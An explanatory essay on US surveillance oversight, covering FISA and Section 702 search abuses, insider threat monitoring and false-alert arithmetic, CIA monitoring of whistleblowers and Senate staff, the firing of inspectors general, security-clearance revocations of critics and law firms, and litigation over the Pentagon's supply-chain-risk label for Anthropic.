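In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It requires the government to show a special court probable cause to believe that the target of a wiretap is a foreign power or its agent. The court's judges come from the ordinary federal courts, which makes them independent of the agencies, but they usually hear only the government's side, in secret.

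Attorney General Levi issued guidelines for the FBI in 1976. Agents could open a full domestic security investigation only if specific facts suggested that people were using or would use force in breach of federal law, and Justice Department lawyers reviewed the cases. Domestic security investigations fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to 626 by September 1976. This was probably the reform that worked fastest, and also the easiest to undo, because any attorney general can rewrite the guidelines. In 2008 one of Levi's successors allowed "assessments", inquiries that need no factual basis for suspicion. The FBI relies on its own staff to report breaches of the rules for assessments, and Congress's auditor, GAO (2026), found that the FBI had not examined whether other tools could catch breaches that staff miss.

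Congress also limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. The limit makes another Hoover unlikely, since a director has less time to build up files and loyal subordinates. The president can still dismiss a director at any time, as Donald Trump did with James Comey in 2017.

### FBI searches of Section 702 data

A later failure gives some idea of how well these reforms work. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to FISA, which lets agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. There were 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Americans' calls and messages with those foreigners end up in the database too. FBI staff can search it for an American's name without a warrant if specific facts make the search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

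From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers noticed a sharp rise in searches that broke this rule. The surveillance court held in 2018 that the FBI's practice violated the law and the Constitution, but serious violations continued through 2021. According to a court opinion reported by McBrien (2023), the FBI had misused the database 278,000 times. Its staff had searched for crime victims, people arrested at protests over the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. The judge signed the opinion in April 2022, and it became public 13 months later.

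This is much less bad than COINTELPRO. The reviewers attributed many of the searches to staff misunderstanding the rule, and there is no public evidence that the FBI used the results to blackmail anyone or break up marriages. But Hoover's FBI also watched several of the same groups.

In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit every one. It also barred political appointees from approving certain sensitive searches. A proposal to require a warrant lost in the House by a single vote. The reported numbers have since fallen a long way, though the FBI changed how it counted:

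| Year | Reported FBI searches for Americans | Problem with the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | Covers searches of several databases at once |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Uses a newer method that gives lower totals |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Uses the newer method |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Leaves out searches made with a filter tool |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Leaves out at least some filter searches |

The filter tool let agents find people who had been in touch with a foreign target and read their messages. The FBI didn't treat this as a search, so it didn't count the uses, record the reasons for them or get approval. Justice Department lawyers discovered the tool in August 2024, but the FBI didn't switch it off until early 2025. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* concludes that the true search totals are unknown.

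Official reviewers are more positive. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) found that the widespread violations appeared to have stopped, though it covered only one year under the new law. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that the government's privacy oversight board put compliance at 98.5% and that the FBI now records use of the filter. Some officials worry that agents have become too nervous to run searches they should run. But in March 2026 the surveillance court raised concerns about filtering tools at several agencies, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), which described the opinion while it was still classified. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a critical briefing based on press reports about the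 opinion, argues that violations have continued and spread to the CIA and the National Security Agency.

The DOJ OIG review credits oversight with bringing the earlier violations to light. That is an improvement on the abuses of the 1960s, which came to light only after a burglary. But the outside overseers work mostly from records that the FBI creates, so a tool that left no record could escape their notice. The FBI's internal audit office has also lost standing. It had more than a dozen vacancies, and in March 2025 the FBI told staff that the office would move under another division and lose its senior post.

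Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. Democrats had refused to extend it while Bill Pulte was in line to be acting director of national intelligence, and Trump had tied the extension to an election bill, as ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026) explains. Collection continues because the court approved another year of it in March. After that approval runs out, probably on March 17, 2027, the government will generally need an order for each target unless Congress acts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

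Supporters want to renew Section 702 through the annual defense bill before a new Congress sits in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, expects "a very different 702" if they wait. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the bill.

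The courts may decide the warrant question first. In a ruling made public in early 2025, a federal judge in New York held that the FBI had needed a warrant to search Section 702 data for the messages of Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident charged with supporting terrorists. No court had reached that conclusion before. At a hearing on April 28, 2026, nearly 15 years after Hasbajrami's arrest, the ACLU (2026) urged an appeals court to uphold the ruling.

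## US insider threat programs since 2011 and the monitoring of whistleblowers

Since 2011, every US agency that handles classified information has had to run an insider threat program. The limits on wiretaps and FBI database searches barely apply to these programs, because staff agree to monitoring when they receive a clearance and see a warning about it when they log in. The programs are also the closest government equivalent to what AI labs are now building.

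### From Manning's leak to a government-wide program

In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. No software detected the copying. The Army arrested her that May because she had told a former hacker about it online and he reported her.

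President Barack Obama responded to the leak in October 2011 with *Executive Order 13587* (2011). The trade press called it the "WikiLeaks Order", as in Route Fifty's *Obama issues 'WikiLeaks Order' to protect classified nets* (2011). The order covers contractors as well as officials. It gave a task force under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence a year to write minimum standards, which came out in November 2012.

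The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* reproduces those standards. Each agency must combine information that separate offices used to hold, including polygraph reports, travel records, financial disclosures, payroll and disciplinary files, and print logs. It must also monitor user activity on classified networks, with software that raises an alert when someone's behavior looks unusual. Program staff compare the alert with the rest of the person's file. If a threat still seems possible, they open an inquiry or refer the case to counterintelligence officers, the police or the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog.

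The standards apply to everyone with a clearance except the president and vice president, so agency heads are formally subject to monitoring too. But each agency head appoints the official in charge of the program and chooses the people who check that it follows the rules.

Section 7 of Obama's order bars the programs from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Under the same section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. An employee whose lawful complaint ends up in an insider threat file therefore has to rely on another law.

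### What the programs have caught

Agencies report each year to their heads and the White House on what their programs have accomplished, but there is no public count of the spies caught or the innocent people investigated. The best-known cases are failures, which probably makes the programs look worse than they are, since an agency that stops someone before any harm is done has little reason to announce it.

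Edward Snowden, a contractor at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million documents by the House intelligence committee's estimate. He flew to Hong Kong on May 20, 2013. The 2012 policy gave agencies 180 days from its issue to set up their programs, and that period ended at almost exactly the same time, so the new system came too late to catch him. Reuters reported in October 2013 that the NSA had not yet installed its newest anti-leak software at his site because the network there lacked the capacity. He would have been hard to catch anyway, because as a system administrator he had legitimate reasons to move large numbers of files. When someone did question his activity, he reportedly had a plausible explanation.

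Snowden also exposed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized this program. Better monitoring might have protected the many legitimate secrets he took, but it might also have kept the program hidden for longer.

In later cases, computer logs did more to identify leakers than to stop them. In 2017, the NSA traced a leaked report to Reality Winner, a contractor, by checking which of the six people who had printed it had also emailed the news site that received it. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, posted secret documents in an online chat group for months before his arrest in 2023. His superiors had twice warned him about looking at intelligence he did not need, but they let him keep his access. Google similarly had logs of Linwei Ding's uploads but failed to act on them.

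In May 2025, after an investigation that began with a tip, the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division. Prosecutors alleged that he had copied secrets onto notepaper by hand, which network monitoring does not record, and tried to pass them to a foreign government.

### Why most alerts are false

Insider threat programs have the same base-rate problem as the loyalty program. Even when they work as intended, most of the people they flag are innocent. The usual illustration is a hypothetical in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science. In it, 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, take a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. Examiners choose how large a response counts as suspicious, and a lower threshold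 catches more spies but also flags more innocent people.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | about 0.5% | about 5% |

The share in the last row depends on three numbers: the base rate, the proportion of spies whom the test catches, and the proportion of innocent people whom it wrongly flags. With the strict threshold these are 0.1%, 80% and 16%:

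(0.001 × 0.80) ÷ (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.16) ≈ 0.005

Only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. A more lenient threshold lets almost all the innocent employees pass, but also most of the spies.

Real polygraph screening would probably do worse, because the council deliberately assumed more accuracy than the research supported. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Screening questions are vaguer, such as whether a person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorized, and two people with the same minor lapse may react differently to them. Fear of seeming guilty can also produce the responses that examiners associate with lying. The council found some evidence that this happens to truthful people who belong to stigmatized groups or are already under suspicion. A spy, on the other hand, may be able to learn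 how to pass.

Polygraphs frighten people into confessing, and they may deter some spies. These effects depend on people believing that the machine works. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily during a real polygraph test than when connected to an inert box they believe is a working polygraph. Congress told the Department of Energy to rework its screening with the Council's study in mind, as the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) recounts.

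Network monitoring has an advantage over a polygraph in that it records what people did, such as copying a file. The arithmetic is the same, however. Consider a hypothetical AI lab with 5,000 employees, in which every number is invented. Five employees are malicious. Another 50 are known critics of the management, who are more likely than their colleagues to write to lawyers or journalists and to keep copies of documents. Over a year, the monitoring software flags:

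- 4 of the 5 malicious employees
- 10 of the 50 critics
- 99 of the other 4,945 employees, or 2%

That makes 113 people, 109 of whom have done nothing malicious. Suppose the security team has time to investigate 20 of them thoroughly. If it chose at random, it would pick about two critics. If the head of security chose all ten critics, each of their files would still begin with a genuine alert, and an auditor who read only the 20 files would see nothing wrong. The software's errors give whoever sorts the alerts discretion over all 113 people, including those who never hear about it. Alerts also stay on file, so the team can ignore one in March and use it in October if the person has started to cause trouble.

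### What a review of alerts would need

Defenders of monitoring can reply that an alert only prompts a review and harms nobody by itself. Similarly, the National Research Council recommended that agencies use a failed polygraph, if at all, only to trigger further investigation and never as the basis for a personnel decision. A second check can also clear many of the innocent people flagged. If a review of the 113 cases cleared 90% of the innocent people and kept 80% of the malicious ones, about 11 innocent people and three malicious ones would remain.

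But that calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's. If the software flags people for contacting journalists and the reviewer then asks whether they have done so, critics who talked to journalists will fail both checks. The council knew of no follow-up test more accurate than the polygraph, and it found no serious research on combining several kinds of screening.

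For the defenders' reply to hold, a review would have to include at least these things:

- a record of every alert, including those the team dropped, so that an auditor can compare the people it pursued with those it did not
- written criteria for pursuing an alert, which the organization sets before it knows whose names will come up
- an auditor whom the head of the organization can neither choose nor dismiss
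- no loss of pay, access or projects because of an alert alone, apart from a short suspension in an emergency
- a chance for the employee to explain before anyone makes a lasting decision

The 2012 standards include some safeguards. They require agencies to document each matter, resolve it promptly, and consult lawyers and civil liberties officials. But they let the agency head choose the overseers, and they do not entitle a person under inquiry to be told about it or to respond.

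### Whistleblowers' emails at the CIA

In February 2014 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told senators that agencies needed a way to monitor clearance holders' "electronic behavior on the job as well as off the job". Two senators from opposite parties, Wyden and Grassley (2014), objected in a letter that June. They accepted that some clearance holders might need closer monitoring, but argued that confidentiality is sometimes a whistleblower's best protection and would disappear if agency leaders routinely received whistleblowers' messages to Congress or an inspector general. Some employees would then keep quiet, and others might go to the press, which could do more damage to security.

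The senators asked for rules against singling out whistleblowers and limits on collecting their protected messages. They also wanted a guarantee that an intercepted complaint would never reach an official it accused. According to Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, Clapper answered that the new monitoring would not intentionally target whistleblowers and that some safeguards were still being developed. emptywheel's *Chuck Grassley* quotes the senator as saying that FBI officials refused to discuss what their program meant for whistleblowers and left the room.

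The CIA had already collected messages of this kind. In March 2014 its security staff told Charles McCullough, the inspector general for all the intelligence agencies, that they had found emails between his head of whistleblower protection and congressional staff during routine counterintelligence monitoring. Most of the emails concerned pending or developing complaints. According to McCullough's memo, quoted in an opinion column in The Hill, CIA security compiled excerpts in a report. The column adds that the CIA's leaders heard about the emails.

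In his notices to Congress, McCullough wrote that the monitoring was lawful but could discourage whistleblowers (Eddington (2018), in *Whistleblowers*). The notices were classified. In April 2014, Senator Grassley asked the CIA to release them. He was still waiting three years later, when he held up the nomination of the CIA's general counsel over the request (Grassley (2017), in *Vote Explanation*). The notices became public in November 2018, after a new inspector general, Michael Atkinson, took up the request. His office announced the release in *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community Delivers Declassified Congressional Notifications* (2018).

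If the monitoring really was routine, CIA staff could have ended up reading about whistleblowers' complaints without looking for whistleblowers. Clapper's assurance that agencies would not intentionally target whistleblowers would not have prevented this. A filter that set aside messages to inspectors general and Congress before CIA staff could read them would have helped, and this is roughly what the two senators wanted.

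### The CIA's search of Senate investigators' computers

A few weeks before CIA security contacted McCullough, CIA officers searched computers that Senate staff were using to investigate the agency. The Senate intelligence committee had been examining the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects since 2009. The CIA let the committee's staff read millions of documents at a CIA building in Virginia, on a network the agency owned and ran. Part of the network was for the staff's own work, and both sides understood that this work was to stay private.

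By January 2014 the CIA suspected Senate staff had obtained an internal review that it had not meant to give them. The review recorded CIA officers' misgivings about the treatment of prisoners. According to *Senate demands public accounting from John Brennan over CIA spying* (Dilanian, 2014), several officials later said the staff had received it through a fault in the CIA's own firewall. CIA officers went into the Senate side of the network to look for the document. CIA director John Brennan ordered them to stop, but the agency's security office then ran a keyword search of all the majority staff's emails on the network and read some of them. The CIA also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Senate staff had committed a crime.

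On March 11 the committee's chairwoman, Dianne Feinstein, described the search on the Senate floor. Brennan denied the accusation the same day, saying that "nothing could be further from the truth" (Government Executive's *CIA Director*, 2014). In July the CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, reported that two CIA lawyers and three computer specialists had improperly accessed the Senate's files. Buckley also found that the specialists had shown "a lack of candor" in their interviews and that the accusation against the Senate staff rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders, but in September he still maintained that he had not lied in March (The Intercept, 2014). The Justice Department brought no charges.

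Brennan then set up a board, chaired by former senator Evan Bayh, to consider discipline. The other members were a former White House lawyer and three senior CIA officers. In December 2014 the board recommended no punishment for any of the five, and the CIA made the findings public the next month. According to the CIA's published statements (2015), the board concluded that the five had acted reasonably while investigating a possible security breach, and that reading five emails belonging to Senate staff was a mistake for which none of them was responsible. The board also disagreed with Buckley, finding too little evidence that CIA staff had lacked candor.

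The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015) makes a reasonable argument. The network held the names of secret agents, every user clicked through a warning about monitoring, and nobody had ever signed an agreement on what the CIA could do if it suspected a breach. CIA staff had also often searched the Senate side for particular documents, sometimes at the request of Senate staff. But the argument applies much better to the first search than to the email search, which went ahead after the director had called a halt. And after the CIA removed 926 documents from the Senate side in 2010, the White House had agreed that this should not happen again without notice, so everyone involved had more than three years to write down rules.

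The inspector general established the main facts within about six months. He had access to the records and could interview the people involved, but the decision to impose a penalty stayed with the director, who followed the board's advice. Just Security's *Torture and the CIA's Unaccountability Boards* criticizes the agency's leaders for picking the board themselves.

### How inspectors general protect whistleblowers

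Most intelligence staff cannot use the appeals open to other civil servants, so inspectors general matter more to them. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send the complaint to the congressional intelligence committees. The inspector general must generally keep the employee's name confidential.

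In October 2012, six weeks before the insider threat standards came out, Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 19, which bans retaliation against whistleblowers. The ban covers decisions about security clearances, which can end an intelligence career without a formal firing. An employee who alleges retaliation can ask for a review, and the agency's inspector general can recommend reinstatement. Congress put similar protections into law in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections*. Contractors such as Snowden did not get comparable protection until 2018.

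The system had its biggest test in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. Atkinson, the inspector general who had released McCullough's notices, judged the complaint urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice, so Atkinson told the committees that it existed. The committees received the complaint within weeks, and the House impeached Trump that December. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April, saying he no longer had full confidence in him.

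### The dismissals of 2025 and the court rulings since

Congress responded to that dismissal and another in 2020 by tightening the law. Since 2022, a president has had to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing an inspector general, according to Law & Crime. On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general by short email, without notice or detailed reasons. They included Robert Storch of the Defense Department, which contains several intelligence agencies.

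Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. That September, eight months after the firings, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them (Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). Giving the required notice would only have kept them in their posts for another 30 days, and Reyes did not consider that loss irreparable harm. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* lists the case as ongoing. As things stand, a president can break the notice rule and still remove an inspector general, even if a court later rules that the removal was unlawful.

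Other federal employees depend on two further bodies, and both have also lost independence. The Office of Special Counsel investigates retaliation against whistleblowers. A judge reinstated its head after Trump fired him, but an appeals court allowed the removal (WBHM's *Trump administration can remove head of federal watchdog agency, appeals court rules*). The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals against dismissal. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld Trump's firing of one of its members, reasoning that the board wields significant executive power (Michigan Public's *Appeals court hands Trump a victory*, 2025). The Supreme Court struck down similar job protections for members of the Federal Trade Commission in the summer of 2026 (WCBI's *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*, 2026).

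There is a serious case for these rulings. Voters elect the president to run the executive branch, and an official whom the president cannot remove answers to nobody they elected. One might make the same objection to an all-powerful security chief. It is less persuasive for inspectors general, because they can investigate and recommend but cannot give an agency orders, and because their findings about a president's allies are of little use if the president can fire them over those findings.

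The courts have not accepted every such claim. In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board held that the attorney general can fire immigration judges and other "inferior officers" without restriction. The full Federal Circuit, which reviews the board's decisions, agreed to reconsider the question, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). In October Jesse Furman, a judge in New York, rejected the administration's argument that the civil service law usurps the president's power (Wagner, 2026, in *Judge*).

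Inspectors general still receive complaints about the monitoring of whistleblowers. In May 2026 James Erdman, a career CIA officer, told a Senate committee that the agency had illegally monitored the computers and phones of a task force working for the director of national intelligence, including the task force's contacts with whistleblowers. Nobody has publicly proved this, and the CIA said that Erdman was not appearing as a whistleblower. On June 2 Grassley (2026) asked Christopher Fox, the inspector general of the intelligence community, to find out whether Erdman's allegation was true.

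## Clearance revocations of critics, lawyers and former officials, 2018 to 2026

A president can act directly against critics by revoking their security clearances. Since 2018 Donald Trump has done this to former officials, a cybersecurity executive, whole law firms and a whistleblowers' lawyer. In 2026 his administration also labeled Anthropic a security risk after the company refused a contract term.

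### What Egan and Webster let courts review

The hearing rights that contractors' employees won after the 1950s let them answer the charges against them, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) largely stopped judges from deciding whether the government reached the right answer. Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine repair base in Bremerton, Washington, lost his job because the Navy denied him a clearance, citing old criminal convictions and a history of drinking. The Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether the Navy had really denied the clearance and had followed its procedures, but not whether the denial was justified. The majority said that nobody has a right to a clearance. Granting one means predicting what someone might do with secrets, and the majority thought outsiders were badly placed to judge such predictions.

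The question before the justices in *Egan* was only whether a statute gave the board authority to review the substance of a clearance denial (quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*). Officials often treat the ruling as if it barred all courts from reviewing clearance decisions. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009) argues that the Court went beyond that question to discuss presidential power, and that officials have relied on those passages ever since. If Fisher is right, Congress could pass a law allowing fuller review.

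The same year, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed another kind of legal challenge in *Webster, Director of Central Intelligence v. Doe* (1988). The CIA had used its director's broad power of dismissal to fire a covert electronics technician after he told the agency that he was gay. The justices held that judges could not review the dismissal under ordinary administrative law, but could hear a claim that it violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly said otherwise. The technician eventually lost his case in 1993.

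He had lost a job, however, and courts disagree about whether *Webster* helps someone who challenges only a clearance decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes a mapping agency employee who asked the Supreme Court to settle this, but the question remains open. The answer matters because a president who revokes a critic's clearance will usually say that national security required it.

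### John Brennan and the letter of 2020

On August 15, 2018, the White House announced that Trump was revoking the clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director who regularly attacked him on television. Former directors usually keep their clearances so that their successors can consult them. The White House cited "erratic conduct and behavior", but Trump told The Wall Street Journal that Brennan had helped lead what Trump considered a sham investigation into Russian interference. The White House also named nine other people whose clearances it was reviewing, most of them critics of Trump.

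Brennan talked about suing but never did. The New York Times reported the following year that the White House had not completed the paperwork, so he may have kept his clearance. The announcement could still have discouraged other former officials from speaking out.

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump went much further. He signed an executive order revoking the clearances of John Bolton, a former national security adviser who had written a hostile memoir, and 49 former intelligence officials. In October 2020, the 49 had signed a letter saying that emails from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of Trump's opponent, looked like a Russian information operation. They admitted having no evidence of Russian involvement. The laptop was genuine, and prosecutors later used it at Hunter Biden's trial.

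In the order, Trump accused the signers of using the authority of the intelligence agencies to influence an election. The accusation had some basis, because Michael Morell, who organized the letter, testified that he did so partly to help Joe Biden. House Republicans also found that Morell and another signer, David Buckley, had CIA contracts at the time. Buckley, as inspector general, had investigated the CIA's search of Senate files. But the CIA's own reviewers had cleared the letter for publication, so signing it was not a leak. The order also penalized everyone on the list without individual review.

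None of the signers appears to have challenged the order in court. Many had retired and lost little. Those who worked for defense contractors had more at stake, because companies that need cleared staff have little use for a consultant without a clearance.

### Chris Krebs and his colleagues at SentinelOne

Chris Krebs was the first director of CISA, the agency that now advises companies on insider threats. Trump fired him in November 2020 after he said that year's election was secure. On April 9, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke Krebs's clearance and investigate his time in government, accusing him of suppressing conservative views and of falsely denying that the election had been rigged.

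The same order suspended the clearances of people at organizations associated with Krebs, pending a review. Trump named one of them, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, where Krebs was a senior executive. He accused no one else there of wrongdoing. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no significant effect on its business, but its shares fell by about 7% the next day. Krebs resigned a week after the order, telling colleagues that he needed to take on the fight outside the company. Reuters asked dozens of cybersecurity companies for comment, and almost none gave one.

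As far as is publicly known, Krebs has not sued over the order, so no judge has ruled on it. The order put pressure on him through colleagues who had nothing to do with the dispute. Someone willing to lose a clearance to speak freely may not be willing to make colleagues lose theirs. The employer also learns that hiring a critic can hurt its business. It can then quietly decline to hire the next critic, who may never find out why.

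### The orders against law firms

In February 2025 Trump suspended the clearances of lawyers at Covington & Burling who had helped Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted him. From March the orders covered whole firms, usually because of a client or a former colleague. They suspended every clearance at the firm and told agencies to cancel its contracts, restrict its lawyers' access to federal buildings, and make government contractors disclose any business with it. Clients with government contracts therefore had a reason to find other lawyers.

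Four of the firms sued, and each won before a different judge:

| Firm | Main connection Trump objected to | Order (2025) | First court order against it | Final ruling for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | Work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign | March 6 | March 12 | May 2 |
| Jenner & Block | Former partner Andrew Weissmann, who helped investigate Russian interference | March 25 | March 28 | May 23 |
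| WilmerHale | Former partner Robert Mueller, who led that investigation | March 27 | March 28 | May 27 |
| Susman Godfrey | Election cases, widely taken to mean its work for Dominion Voting Systems | April 9 | April 15 | June 27 |

The first court orders came within days but dealt mainly with contracts and access to buildings. The judges ruled on the clearances only in their final decisions, which found that Trump had violated the First Amendment by punishing the firms for their clients and associations. They distinguished *Egan* because Trump had suspended everyone's clearances at once, without anyone making a prediction about any particular lawyer.

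Nine other firms made deals with Trump instead, promising about $940 million in free legal work for causes he supported. Only one of them, Paul Weiss, had received an order of its own, which Trump issued on March 14, 2025, citing among other things a former partner who had helped investigate him in New York. Paul Weiss settled within a week, although a judge had by then blocked most of the similar order against Perkins Coie. Paul Weiss's chairman, Brad Karp, said the order could have destroyed the firm because clients thought it would be out of favor with the government even if it won in court. That fear was reasonable, since Perkins Coie's 15 biggest clients, which brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue, all had or wanted government work.

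Trump withdrew the March 14 order against Paul Weiss a week later, as soon as the firm agreed to terms that included free legal work. Free legal work would not remove any security risk from the lawyers' clearances, so the withdrawal is probably the best evidence that the clearances were a bargaining chip.

The government appealed all four rulings. In March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop the appeals, then changed its mind a day later. The D.C. Circuit consolidated them and scheduled argument for May 14, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Law Firms in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees and Affirmance* (2026). The government's case is strongest on clearances, because it can cite *Egan* to defend that part of the orders even if the rest is struck down. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, countered in its own brief that every part must be struck down because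 the same unlawful motive was behind them all.

### Mark Zaid

Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents intelligence officers and whistleblowers, was on the legal team of the officer whose 2019 complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump called Zaid a sleazeball at the time. In March 2025 Trump included him in a list of people whose clearances he said were no longer "in the national interest". The list, which gave no further reason for anyone on it, also included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and two prosecutors who had brought cases against Trump.

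Revoking such a lawyer's clearance also harms the lawyer's clients. An intelligence officer who wants to report wrongdoing often cannot explain it without discussing classified information, and few private lawyers are cleared to hear it.

Zaid sued in May 2025. That December, nine months after the revocation, Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore his clearance while the case continued. Ali found that Zaid would probably succeed in showing that the government had retaliated against him for representing its opponents and denied him due process. Under the order, agencies could still act against him after an ordinary individual review. The government appealed, so his case also gives the D.C. Circuit a chance to decide how far *Egan* extends.

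### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms barred using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and said he would otherwise label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what the country needs.

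Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on March 3, under two laws.

Many agencies complied before a judge had looked at the matter. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California collected their messages in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). State Department staff were instructed to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", and the Securities and Exchange Commission told its staff to take Claude off a website. Several law firms suggested to defense contractors that they reconsider their dealings with the company.

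The government's best argument is that an army has to know its tools will work, and that elected officials should not need a company's permission to fight a lawful war. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought someone had violated one of its limits on Claude's use. He later said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

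Anthropic replied that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It also said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told officials the company did not object to the operation. It had also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. At a hearing in May, its lawyer argued that a government dissatisfied with a model can just not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

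Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and issued a final ruling for Anthropic on August 27. The narrower of the two laws concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond before acting. The government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could interfere with installed models and now argued that new ones might contain hidden flaws, but Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. She thought the government's other conduct showed that it did not really fear sabotage. Michael had emailed Anthropic on March 4 that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and officials later discussed using the company's new Mythos model.

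The challenge under the broader law went straight to the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed Anthropic's likely losses, which it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also held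 that the lack of advance notice did no harm, because Anthropic had objected afterwards and failed.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that words such as "sabotage" in the law implied deception, and that Congress had not meant to cover "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind.

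The two courts may both be right about the definitions, since they were reading different laws and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's interpretation. Their findings about motive are much harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. That fits the timing, as Anthropic had campaigned for years without losing any government work. But Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted to stop using Claude, but not why Trump also banned it at agencies that have nothing to do with war.

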